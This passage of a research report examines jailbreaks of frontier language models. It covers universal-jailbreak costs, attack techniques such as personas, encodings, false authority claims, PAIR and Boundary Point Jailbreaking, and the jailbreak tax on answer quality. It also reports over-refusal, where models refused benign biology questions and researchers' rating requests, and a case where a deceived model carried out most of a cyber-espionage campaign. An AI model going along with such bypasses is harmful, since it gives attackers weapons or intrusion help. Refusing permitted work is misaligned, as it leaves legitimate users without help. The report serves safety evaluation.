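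Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI for red-teaming versions of the system. FAR.AI had therefore attacked Anthropic's defences before it ranked them against other companies'. Anthropic may have fixed weaknesses that FAR.AI reported, which would give Claude some advantage in FAR.AI's test.

### FAR.AI's test of four flagship models

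Timm and colleagues had 1,500 combinations of their 67 techniques to test. Of these, 1,000 were random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The team had 360 harmful requests to test them on, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests were the technical ones that outside experts had rated. The other half stated a harmful aim openly in less technical language, and outside experts did not rate them.

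To count as universal, a jailbreak had to work on at least 75% of a domain's requests, or 54 of 72. There were 36 requests of each kind, so it had to work on at least 18 of each. This excludes jailbreaks that work well on technical questions but fail whenever the harmful purpose is obvious, or the reverse.

Running every jailbreak on every request would have taken 540,000 prompts per model, so the researchers tested in three stages. They first tried each jailbreak on eight requests per domain and kept it for any domain where it worked on at least four. They then tried the remaining jailbreaks on 24 new requests per domain, again keeping those that worked on at least half. They ran only these on the full set of 72 requests.

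The first stage saved a lot of money and probably missed few universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak with a measured success rate of 75% would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least four times out of eight, while one with a rate of 20% would have about a 6% chance.

In the first stage, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium reasoning setting, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran at their highest. Timm and colleagues say that more reasoning generally makes models harder to jailbreak. The two stronger models resisted the attacks without that advantage.

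Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, about one in every 16 combinations, and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, about one in every 56. Of the 500 combinations that the red-teamer chose without tailoring them to either model, 77% were universal on Grok and 46% on Gemini. Neither search found any universal jailbreaks on the two stronger models or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

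Expertise mostly made attacks more effective against the same weak points. When the ten pairings of the two weaker models with the five domains were ranked by success rate, the order was almost the same for random and expert-chosen jailbreaks, with a correlation of 0.93. Many more of the expert's jailbreaks were universal in three or more domains. A developer could therefore find most of its weak areas through random testing, but would underestimate how effectively a skilled attacker could exploit them.

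FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside these results. The standard requires that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks can reliably get a model to give practical help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Version 1.0 covers only static attacks. Timm and colleagues chose attacks that other developers already defend against, so they regard failure as evidence of poor engineering, but they don't take a pass as evidence that a model is secure.

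To meet the standard, they recommend monitoring a model's reasoning and activations, and filtering inputs and outputs separately, with filters that can read common encodings and consider earlier messages in the conversation. They also recommend training the model to prioritise the developer's instructions over the user's, and testing both single and combined jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that all the weaknesses FAR.AI found are fixable because other companies already use these defences. The results for Claude and GPT support that view for static attacks.

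### What a universal jailbreak costs

The $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro are averages, calculated by dividing the total FAR.AI spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. That implies a total of roughly $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. Neither search found a universal jailbreak in biology on Grok 4.5, so the full report does not support the claim in FAR.AI's announcement that $58 is enough for an attack that works in "every domain we tested".

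An attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the expected cost for someone who tests random combinations one at a time, gives each a quick trial and then runs a longer test on the promising ones:

expected cost = price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy factor

The quick trial takes 8 queries and the full test 103. If s is the average chance that a candidate passes the trial, then:

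queries per candidate = 8 + s × (103 − 8)

The number 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. A sample of that size gives the attacker an 80% chance of accepting a jailbreak that truly works 85% of the time, and a 5% chance of accepting one that truly works 75% of the time.

The redundancy factor corrects for near-copies. Ten working jailbreaks that rely on the same idea amount to one weakness, and they are harder to find by chance than ten unrelated ones. Timm and colleagues measure the similarity of two jailbreaks by dividing the number of techniques they share by the number of different techniques used in either, leaving out any technique that every candidate uses. If one jailbreak uses a persona, an encoding and a follow-up message, and another uses the same persona and encoding with a false claim of authority, they share two of four techniques and score 0.5. The factor is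 1 if all the successful jailbreaks are unrelated, and 10 if there are ten equally strong ones with identical techniques.

For example, suppose each query costs two cents, one candidate in ten passes the trial, the attacker has to try 50 candidates and the redundancy factor is 2. Each candidate takes an average of 17.5 queries, so the expected cost is 0.02 × 17.5 × 50 × 2, or $35. The table shows FAR.AI's estimates.

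| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

An attacker who skipped the quick trial would pay more. The cost would be $719 to $954 on Grok in the four domains where FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks, and $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini. The announcement lists only $24 for cyber on Grok, but this appears to be another average per jailbreak found.

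These estimates cover only the cost of queries. They assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and they leave out the attacker's time and the cost of replacing accounts that a provider closes. The ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts. Timm and colleagues varied the length of the quick trial, the pass marks and the other settings, and Grok was always the cheapest model to jailbreak, followed by Gemini.

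### Putting a price on finding nothing

If a search finds no universal jailbreak, the average cost per jailbreak would require dividing by zero. The search still provides some information, because a thousand failures would be unlikely if universal jailbreaks were common. Suppose a share p of all possible random combinations is universal. The chance that n independent tries all miss is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably consistent with finding nothing, set that chance to 5%:

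(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 1,000 failures, p could be as high as 0.3%, or three universal jailbreaks per thousand combinations. At that rate, an attacker would try about 333 combinations on average before finding one. FAR.AI multiplies a number like this by the cost of testing each combination to get its lower bound of $14,200, which works out to roughly $43 per combination.

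Timm and colleagues interpret the bound to mean, with 95% confidence, that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. This is slightly too strong, because the bound applies to the average cost, and some attackers will spend less. At a success rate of 0.3%, an attacker has about a one-in-four chance of succeeding within the first 100 combinations, for less than a third of the $14,200.

The bound is also identical in all 12 cells where the search found nothing, including biology on Grok and Gemini, even though the cost formula depends on each model's price per query. Leaving out the quick trial doesn't change the bound, but it raises the cost for Grok's other domains about five to seven times. The bound therefore looks like a single ceiling applied to all of those cells. It can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break, or whether either is better defended in biology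 than Grok.

More importantly, the bound applies only to random combinations of these 67 techniques, because the rule of three assumes that the next attempt comes from the same pool as the failed ones. A thousand such failures are little evidence of how often someone would succeed by inventing a technique or by revising a failed prompt after reading the refusal. Some of the failures may also have been successes, since FAR.AI's judge missed about a quarter of real jailbreaks (see the previous section).

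### Why adaptive attackers still get through

Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because each one needs its own search against the live model, which was impractical for thousands of combinations and hundreds of requests. They expect adaptive attacks to matter most against the best-defended models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. Researchers have automated adaptive attacks, including attacks on systems guarded by classifiers.

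The UK institute's success against GPT-5.6 Sol fits this account. A looser definition of success is unlikely to explain the result, because the definition that Davies of the institute gave is probably stricter than FAR.AI's.

The two organisations also measured different resources. FAR.AI calculated the price of the queries in a search that needs no skill once the software exists, while adapting the attack by hand mainly takes a red-teamer's expert time.

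A test by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, suggests that persistent attempts can also succeed without a universal jailbreak. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*, investigators tested two scenarios, a bombing and an attack on the power grid, each on two of the four most-used chatbots. All four refused at first. The investigators then tried role-play, encodings, harmless-looking pretexts and gradual escalation, and each chatbot produced an attack plan in under 12 hours.

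The GAO tested consumer models from the spring of 2026, including Gemini 3 Flash and versions of Claude 4, so the result does not apply directly to Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not disclose which company's model produced which plan. Neither scenario involved biology, the one domain where FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models tested. The GAO's test shows that ordinary techniques could defeat four major products on one task each, which is much easier than getting them to answer most requests in a domain.

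*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco researchers also used conversations to obtain information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%. That is the highest rate, so it doesn't show how the best-defended model performed. However, the researchers found that no model resisted completely, which agrees with the UK institute's experience.

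### The newest models

By December 2026, both of the strongest models in FAR.AI's test had successors. Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes a record of safety tests called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Its chemical and biological safeguard benchmarks include 54 models. Both benchmarks use single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks and report the chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards. The table shows three models from November 2026.

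| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These low rates are per attempt, and a determined attacker makes more than one. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 50 attempts would break GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards about 51% of the time and its biological safeguards about 77% of the time. The real figures are probably lower, because requests differ in difficulty. Still, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker found chemical and biological safeguards weakening under sustained pressure.

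Gray Swan's benchmarks count a single success as a break, so their break rates can't be compared with FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks. A model could have a 3% break rate and no universal jailbreak if different attacks worked on different requests.

Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people attack anonymous models for prizes. In the November 2026 round, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8%) broke a model. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke any model, and they averaged 133 breaks each, so skill or persistence evidently matters a lot. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even at 0.3%, a thousand attempts would produce about three breaks, and the average participant made more than 1,200 attempts.

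Gray Swan has commercial ties to companies it ranks. Its website lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK institute among the organisations that trust it. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings.

Tests of a finished product can't show which layer of safeguards blocked a request. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had access to several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, including some with the biological classifiers switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes testing them with requests for help evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. With full safeguards, every version refused every request. With the classifiers off, the first version refused only 2.1%, although earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them without classifiers.

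An outside tester using the full product would have seen perfect results even though one of its two main layers of defense was almost absent. In some cases the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then helped, but SecureBio warns that a user could apply the same help to a harmful sequence. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

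These requests contained no jailbreaks, so they don't measure how well either layer would resist an attack, but they do show what protection would have remained if someone had bypassed the classifiers or OpenAI had switched them off for a trusted customer. Testing each layer alone is the only reliable way to find this kind of gap, and it requires the developer's cooperation.

### The cost in refused questions

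A developer can make any model harder to bypass by blocking more, but this also increases over-refusal, the refusal or blocking of harmless requests. Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier blocks 95% of harmful exchanges and 0.5% of harmless ones. In a million exchanges, it would block 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones. A second classifier that cleared 90% of these false alarms would leave about 500, which is another reason to use two stages.

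Harmful biology requests are hard to separate from legitimate ones, because the same knowledge can serve vaccine research and weapons development. Anthropic has restricted more of these requests as its models have become more capable. According to a September 2026 company report quoted in The Western Journal's *Anthropic*, safeguards on older models such as Claude Opus 4 mainly targeted help for novices trying to recreate known bioweapons, while those on newer models such as Claude Fable 5 "restrict access to a wide range of dual-use biological research queries". Part of Fable 5's resistance to bypasses may therefore come from refusing more biology requests rather than from recognising attacks better.

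FAR.AI's leaderboard can't distinguish between these explanations because it scores only harmful requests. A model that refused every question about biology would get a perfect score in that domain. FORTRESS, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, tests models on both adversarial requests and harmless counterparts, so a model that refused everything would fail on all the harmless ones.

SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark applies the same idea to biology. Its 542 prompts fall into three tiers: the most dangerous topics, which SecureBio thinks developers should restrict; risky research that verified scientists should be able to discuss; and harmless or borderline biology that should be open to everyone. The benchmark separately measures the share of hazardous prompts that a model refuses and the share of benign prompts that it answers.

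The second score can be very low. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the benign prompts in October 2026. The figure rose to about 57% in early November, while most other models' scores stayed flat. Some of these prompts are deliberately close to the boundary, so the model would refuse a much smaller share of ordinary questions. But a biologist whose work lies near that boundary would have found it unhelpful most of the time in October.

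The jump also means that a safety result can go out of date while the model's name stays the same. A developer can adjust a classifier's threshold at any time, and a change that lets through more harmless questions may also let through more harmful ones. SecureBio now repeats its test regularly for this reason.

Over-refusal can even hinder safety testing. When Timm and colleagues asked other models to rate the harmfulness of their draft requests, proprietary models refused so often that the researchers used open-weight ones instead. Giving verified researchers a less restricted version of a model would help, as SecureBio's middle tier implies. But it would also weaken protection against anyone who gained that access dishonestly, and refusals trained into the model would still block some legitimate work after the developer switched off the classifiers.

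## How harmful is what a bypassed model produces?

In a successful jailbreak, a model complies with a request it should have refused. The potential harm also depends on whether the answer is correct, whether it adds anything to what people can find elsewhere, and whether someone could act on it. Suppose the restaurant's assistant gives the customer a recipe for the secret sauce. The assistant may have made it up, or the real recipe may already be in a cookbook. Even with the real recipe, the customer may lack the skill to make the sauce. An attack success rate usually measures compliance and, at best, a judge's impression of the answer.

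### Compliant answers that help nobody

In 2023 a research team claimed that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic bypassed GPT-4's restrictions 43% of the time. They printed the opening of one answer, which looked like dangerous instructions. When Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, they read the answers to the end and found that most were vacuous or incoherent.

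Five paid raters scored 1,361 answers that four models gave under 17 jailbreaks, to check StrongREJECT, a benchmark that scores answers from 0 to 1. On average, keyword matching scored the answers 0.48 higher than the raters did, while StrongREJECT scored them only 0.01 higher.

Souly and colleagues then scored 37 jailbreaks on three models. On GPT-4o, only two averaged above 0.5, and the best averaged 0.74. Choosing the best jailbreak for each request raised the average to 0.95. An attacker who tried all 37 and could recognise a good answer could therefore get one for almost any request on the list.

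The researchers suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable as well as more willing to comply, and ran two experiments in which refusals could not affect the result. In one, they gave the jailbroken requests to Dolphin, an open model that its makers had trained not to refuse. In the other, they applied the same jailbreaks to harmless exam questions and gave them to GPT-4o. In both, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in safety-trained models tended to produce the worst answers. Part of this pattern may come from the measurement. The researchers used keyword matching to detect refusals, so a jailbreak that makes a model write nonsense would count as very good at preventing them.

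StrongREJECT also doesn't measure whether an answer is true. The judge rates how convincing the answer is, and the instructions, which Nguyen and colleagues reprint, are to choose the higher score when unsure, so a fluent but false answer could get full marks.

### The jailbreak tax

Checking whether weapons instructions are correct takes rare expertise, and nobody should test them by following them. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They used system prompts to tell some Llama models to refuse questions about biology or mathematics, and fine-tuned others to do so. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to mention crimes and weapons, which triggered the model's own refusals. As a baseline, they also reworded the same problems to mention unicorns and magic potions,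 so that they would not blame the jailbreak for errors caused by strange wording alone.

They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy

The jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions the model answered, so refusals don't count as mistakes. If a model normally gets 80% of questions right and gets 60% of its jailbroken answers right, the tax is 25%.

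The loss of accuracy varied widely between attacks. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school problems. An attack called PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request until the target answers, cut that accuracy by 91%, to about one correct answer in twelve. Many-shot jailbreaking and fine-tuning the refusals away barely reduced accuracy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a similar attack got answers to more than 99% of the problems, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

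An attack's success rate did not predict how good the answers were. Many-shot jailbreaking, for example, preserved the model's accuracy but worked on fewer than 20% of the biology questions in one test. The loss of accuracy was not consistently larger on harder mathematics problems.

PAIR greatly reduced accuracy on mathematics problems but was one of the two most effective jailbreaks in the StrongREJECT tests, perhaps because the two studies used different kinds of task. A mathematics problem has one right answer, and a small change in the wording can alter that answer. Nikolić and colleagues told the attacking model not to change the question, but it could still surround the question with distracting material. StrongREJECT's requests can have many acceptable answers, and its judge gives convincing ones higher scores. A judge without the solution might well have been convinced by a jailbroken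 model's response to one of the mathematics problems, which gave detailed reasoning but arrived at 7 when the correct answer was 20.

### Whether the loss has shrunk

Nikolić and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 and found that the larger models lost about as much as the smaller ones. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found larger differences between newer models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They ran 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's models, using harmless multiple-choice questions from five biology and science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to maximum, lost 7.7%.

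Much of the improvement comes from more capable models being better at reading ciphers. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks encode the request, and a model that can't decode a question can't answer it well. Claude Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks without ciphers reduce performance very little on every model more capable than Haiku 4.5.

None of the 28 jailbreaks uses a second model to rewrite the request, the approach that had the largest losses in the earlier study. So the loss has shrunk for ciphers and fixed templates on one company's models, but it may still be large for attacks like PAIR.

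Performance fell more on tasks that need more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, it fell by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 12.0% on a benchmark that mostly tests recall. In a preliminary test on a longer task, in which the model worked as an agent, performance fell by an average of 40% for a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals. Zhu and colleagues suggest that small errors build up over many steps, though they did not test this.

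A small loss of accuracy at each step can plausibly cause a large drop in success on a long project. Suppose a project has 20 steps, a model gets each one right 95% of the time, and nobody corrects its mistakes. If the errors are independent, the project succeeds about 36% of the time. A jailbreak that lowers the accuracy of each step by 7.7%, to about 88%, would cut the success rate to about 7%. The drop would be much smaller for a skilled user who catches errors along the way.

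Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past a guarded model's classifiers, so the accuracy lost with those that do matters more than the average over all 28. Some complex ciphers got more than half of 25 prohibited biology requests past Anthropic's classifiers, but the models lost about a third of their accuracy. Another jailbreak got 84% of the requests past the classifiers on two of the three models tested and lowered accuracy by 10% to 14%. Only Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that places a machine-generated string before the request, combined high evasion with almost no loss of accuracy. It got 92% to 100% of the requests through on all three models, and Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy. The answers probably stay good because the attack leaves the question itself unchanged.

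Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe. They work at Anthropic, and the finding is unfavorable to their employer's safeguards. However, their figures may understate how much jailbreaks reduce performance. They tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak and benchmark, which an attacker without an answer key could not do. Multiple-choice tests also give credit for lucky guesses.

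### What a novice gains over the internet

A correct answer adds little harm if a search engine would have supplied it. StrongREJECT can't measure that added harm, because Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer within an hour. A perfect score shows that the safeguards failed, but the attacker may have learned nothing new.

Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than with the other means available. Measuring it requires a comparison group without the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from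 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups attempted five laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus from its known genetic sequence. The materials were harmless stand-ins. Participants received goals but no protocols, had to choose their own materials from a long list, and could try each task as often as they liked. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group a sample came from.

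The main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five people without (6.6%). The trial therefore found no evidence of uplift, but it could easily have missed some. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people succeeded, they estimate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

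In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The group with models also had the higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. After the trial, the researchers used a statistical model to combine the results from all five tasks. They estimated that access to language models multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a modest reduction to more than a doubling, though a gain is more likely.

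The effect was small partly because the models gave wrong answers. Their instructions for cell culture were usable, but in the cloning task they often supplied incorrect genetic sequences and materials, which novices would struggle to notice. The other reason was that the tasks required manual skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and the group with models considered them less useful in the last week than in the second week.

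Novices gain much more on tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose to about three and a half times its original level. But the models did not help with long-form virology tasks, where novices averaged 0.53 with them and 0.58 without. Results on short questions and coding exercises may therefore overstate what a novice could do with the same model in a long project.

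Participants in the laboratory trial did not have to jailbreak the models, because the companies had switched off their safety classifiers for it. Hong and colleagues mention only the classifiers, so the models probably kept their refusal training, but the tasks were harmless enough that this may have made little difference. The trial therefore estimates how much a largely unrestricted model helps a novice. Someone who had to bypass the same model's safeguards would probably gain less, since they would spend time finding a jailbreak and some of the answers might be worse.

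The same may not be true of later models. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only partway through. Newer models may make fewer of the errors that hindered participants, and specialised biology tools already make fewer errors in sequence analysis. People are also getting more practice at using models. For these reasons, Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case.

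### What models can do without safeguards

Developers estimate the worst case by testing a version of a model with its refusals removed. This gives a rough ceiling on what a jailbreak could release, because the jailbreak tax does not apply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in June, reports such tests for Claude Mythos 5. The publicly available Claude Fable 5 is the same underlying model with extra safeguards.

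Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In July, Anthropic came to the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5.

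The strongest evidence on the second threshold came from an exercise with a harmless purpose, planning how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using language models and had 16 hours to produce a plan. Two of the three non-specialist teams produced better plans than all of the specialist teams. Independent graders estimated that such plans would take an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

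Anthropic thinks this suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how large the advantage would have been without it. The 72.5 days are also an estimate, since nobody did the work unaided. In a separate chemical trial, seven chemists with the model did better than a comparison group of three who had only the internet. This is useful evidence, but the sample is very small.

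Testers also found that Mythos 5 made errors that matter for a would-be attacker. It made arithmetic mistakes and gave different estimates when asked again. It presented invented and sourced figures in equally confident language, so users could tell them apart only by working out the figures independently, which the people who most need a model's help are least able to do. Anthropic found that users with more expertise got more out of the model, though non-experts benefited too. The chemical attack plans were plausible on paper, but untested physics and the difficulty of scaling up remained obstacles.

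These results are hard to compare with the laboratory trial. Anthropic tested a model about a year newer, mostly with trained scientists, and graded written plans. Hong and colleagues tested novices and graded physical samples. Any of these differences could explain why Anthropic found substantial help and the laboratory trial found little. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, although outside experts did some of the testing and grading.

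The tests show roughly how harmful a jailbreak could be if it defeated Fable 5's safeguards without much loss of quality. They don't measure how likely such a jailbreak is. The upper limit they give is approximate because the version without refusals still showed some reluctance on a small fraction of harmful biology tasks.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In at least one well-documented case, attackers bypassed a model's safeguards and used it to cause serious harm. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes suspicious activity that the company detected in mid-September of that year and attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

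According to the law firm Paul, Weiss's summary *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, the attackers posed as a cybersecurity company running defensive tests. Claude then did 80% to 90% of the operation with little human involvement. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A weaker source, The AI Track's *Anthropic Reports Cyber-Espionage Campaign by Chinese State Group*, reports that the group gained confirmed access to some high-value targets.

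The attackers used an ordinary bypass, a false claim about who they were and why they were asking. Security testers legitimately ask models to probe computer systems, so a model that can't check the claim has little basis for telling an attacker from a tester. The bypass was so harmful because Claude could act. A novice with laboratory instructions still has to carry them out, whereas these attackers had the model do most of the work. In cases like this, there is little difference between a compliant answer and a usable one.

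The campaign can't be used to measure uplift, because nobody knows what a state-sponsored group with skilled people and other tools would have achieved without Claude. The 80% to 90% figure describes how the work was divided, so it doesn't show how much of the damage depended on the model. The case also doesn't give a success rate for the bypass, because Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects. It does show that the developer's monitoring can still detect an attacker who gets past a model's refusals.

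The models available then were also weaker. Anthropic wrote at the time that models' cyber capabilities had doubled in six months in its evaluations. By June 2026, it had added classifiers to Fable 5 that send cybersecurity requests to an older model, and it described breaking them as extremely difficult but possible. A similar deception would now also have to get past those classifiers, but an attacker who succeeded would have a far more capable model.

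### Harms that need no expertise

Much prohibited content can cause harm without a laboratory or technical skill. StrongREJECT's six categories include harassment and discrimination, deception, violence and sexual content, all of which the major developers forbid. A threatening message can frighten its recipient as soon as they read it. Incitement requires someone to act on it, but that person needs no further help from the model.

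Correctness matters much less for these harms, because disinformation is deliberately false and an insult has no right answer. The jailbreak tax on mathematics or biology is therefore a poor guide to how well a bypassed model would write abuse. StrongREJECT rates how convincing an answer is, which is a weakness for judging technical instructions but suits deceptive text fairly well.

A model adds little to a single abusive message, which almost anyone can write, but it can add much more when someone wants hundreds, each with different wording and details about its target. Reliability also matters less for harassment on this scale. If a jailbreak works on one attempt in ten, a program that makes a thousand attempts gets about a hundred messages, and the harasser loses almost no time or money on the failures. The same jailbreak would be nearly useless for a long technical project in which every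 step depends on the last.

For some of this content, people don't even need a jailbreak. Plain requests for prohibited sexual content often worked in the MLCommons tests.

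## When is a bypass serious enough to act on?

Probably no model resists every jailbreak, so developers and governments have to decide which ones need urgent repair and which, if any, justify withdrawing a product. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch, following a report of a single bypass. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone, though it considered the bypass minor. No agreed scale for rating a jailbreak's severity existed at the time, but two drafts appeared over the next five months.

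### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a public release.

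Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use to break into a system. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The statement gives no further details of the technique.

On 12 June, after learning of Amazon's report, the government placed export controls on both models. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

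On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic also promised officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so they could test both before release.

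### How serious was the bypass?

The government was probably concerned because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underneath. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A bypass that defeated enough of Fable 5's safeguards could have given the public the same abilities. Anthropic, Amazon and the government then spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence, so on 12 June officials probably did not know how much the technique could unlock. A suspension can be reversed, unlike an attack, but this one also took the model away from people who were using it to find and repair flaws.

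In its defence, Anthropic said that in its own tests, weaker models including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 also found the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw. If an attacker can get the same result from a weaker model, bypassing Fable 5 gains them nothing on that task. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

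This is a good argument about the particular vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but a weaker one about the technique. Someone who used the same bypass on more difficult code might have found flaws that the other models would miss. Finding a known flaw again can also be easier than discovering it, especially if the tester points the model to the right part of the program. Anthropic didn't explain in its statement how it ran the tests, and it had a strong interest in the result. The government's decision to lift the controls gives the comparison some support, but officials also got a new classifier and a list of commitments.

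Anthropic described what the bypass allowed as routine defensive work, which is hard to reconcile with the rules it published in July. Anthropic classifies cybersecurity requests as prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use or benign. Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find is low-risk. Developing exploits is high-risk, and Anthropic intends its classifiers to block it. It therefore seems that the safeguards should have stopped the exploit demonstration, even if it was easy to get elsewhere. The dispute is about how much that failure would help an attacker.

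Some outside researchers did not share Anthropic's view of such cases. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the suspension in arguing that limited jailbreaks in high-risk domains are still dangerous, though they call the jailbreak in this case "alleged". They also argue that developers have an incentive to understate severity, because admitting to a serious jailbreak damages their reputation. That incentive is a reason to want an independent test, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's results were wrong.

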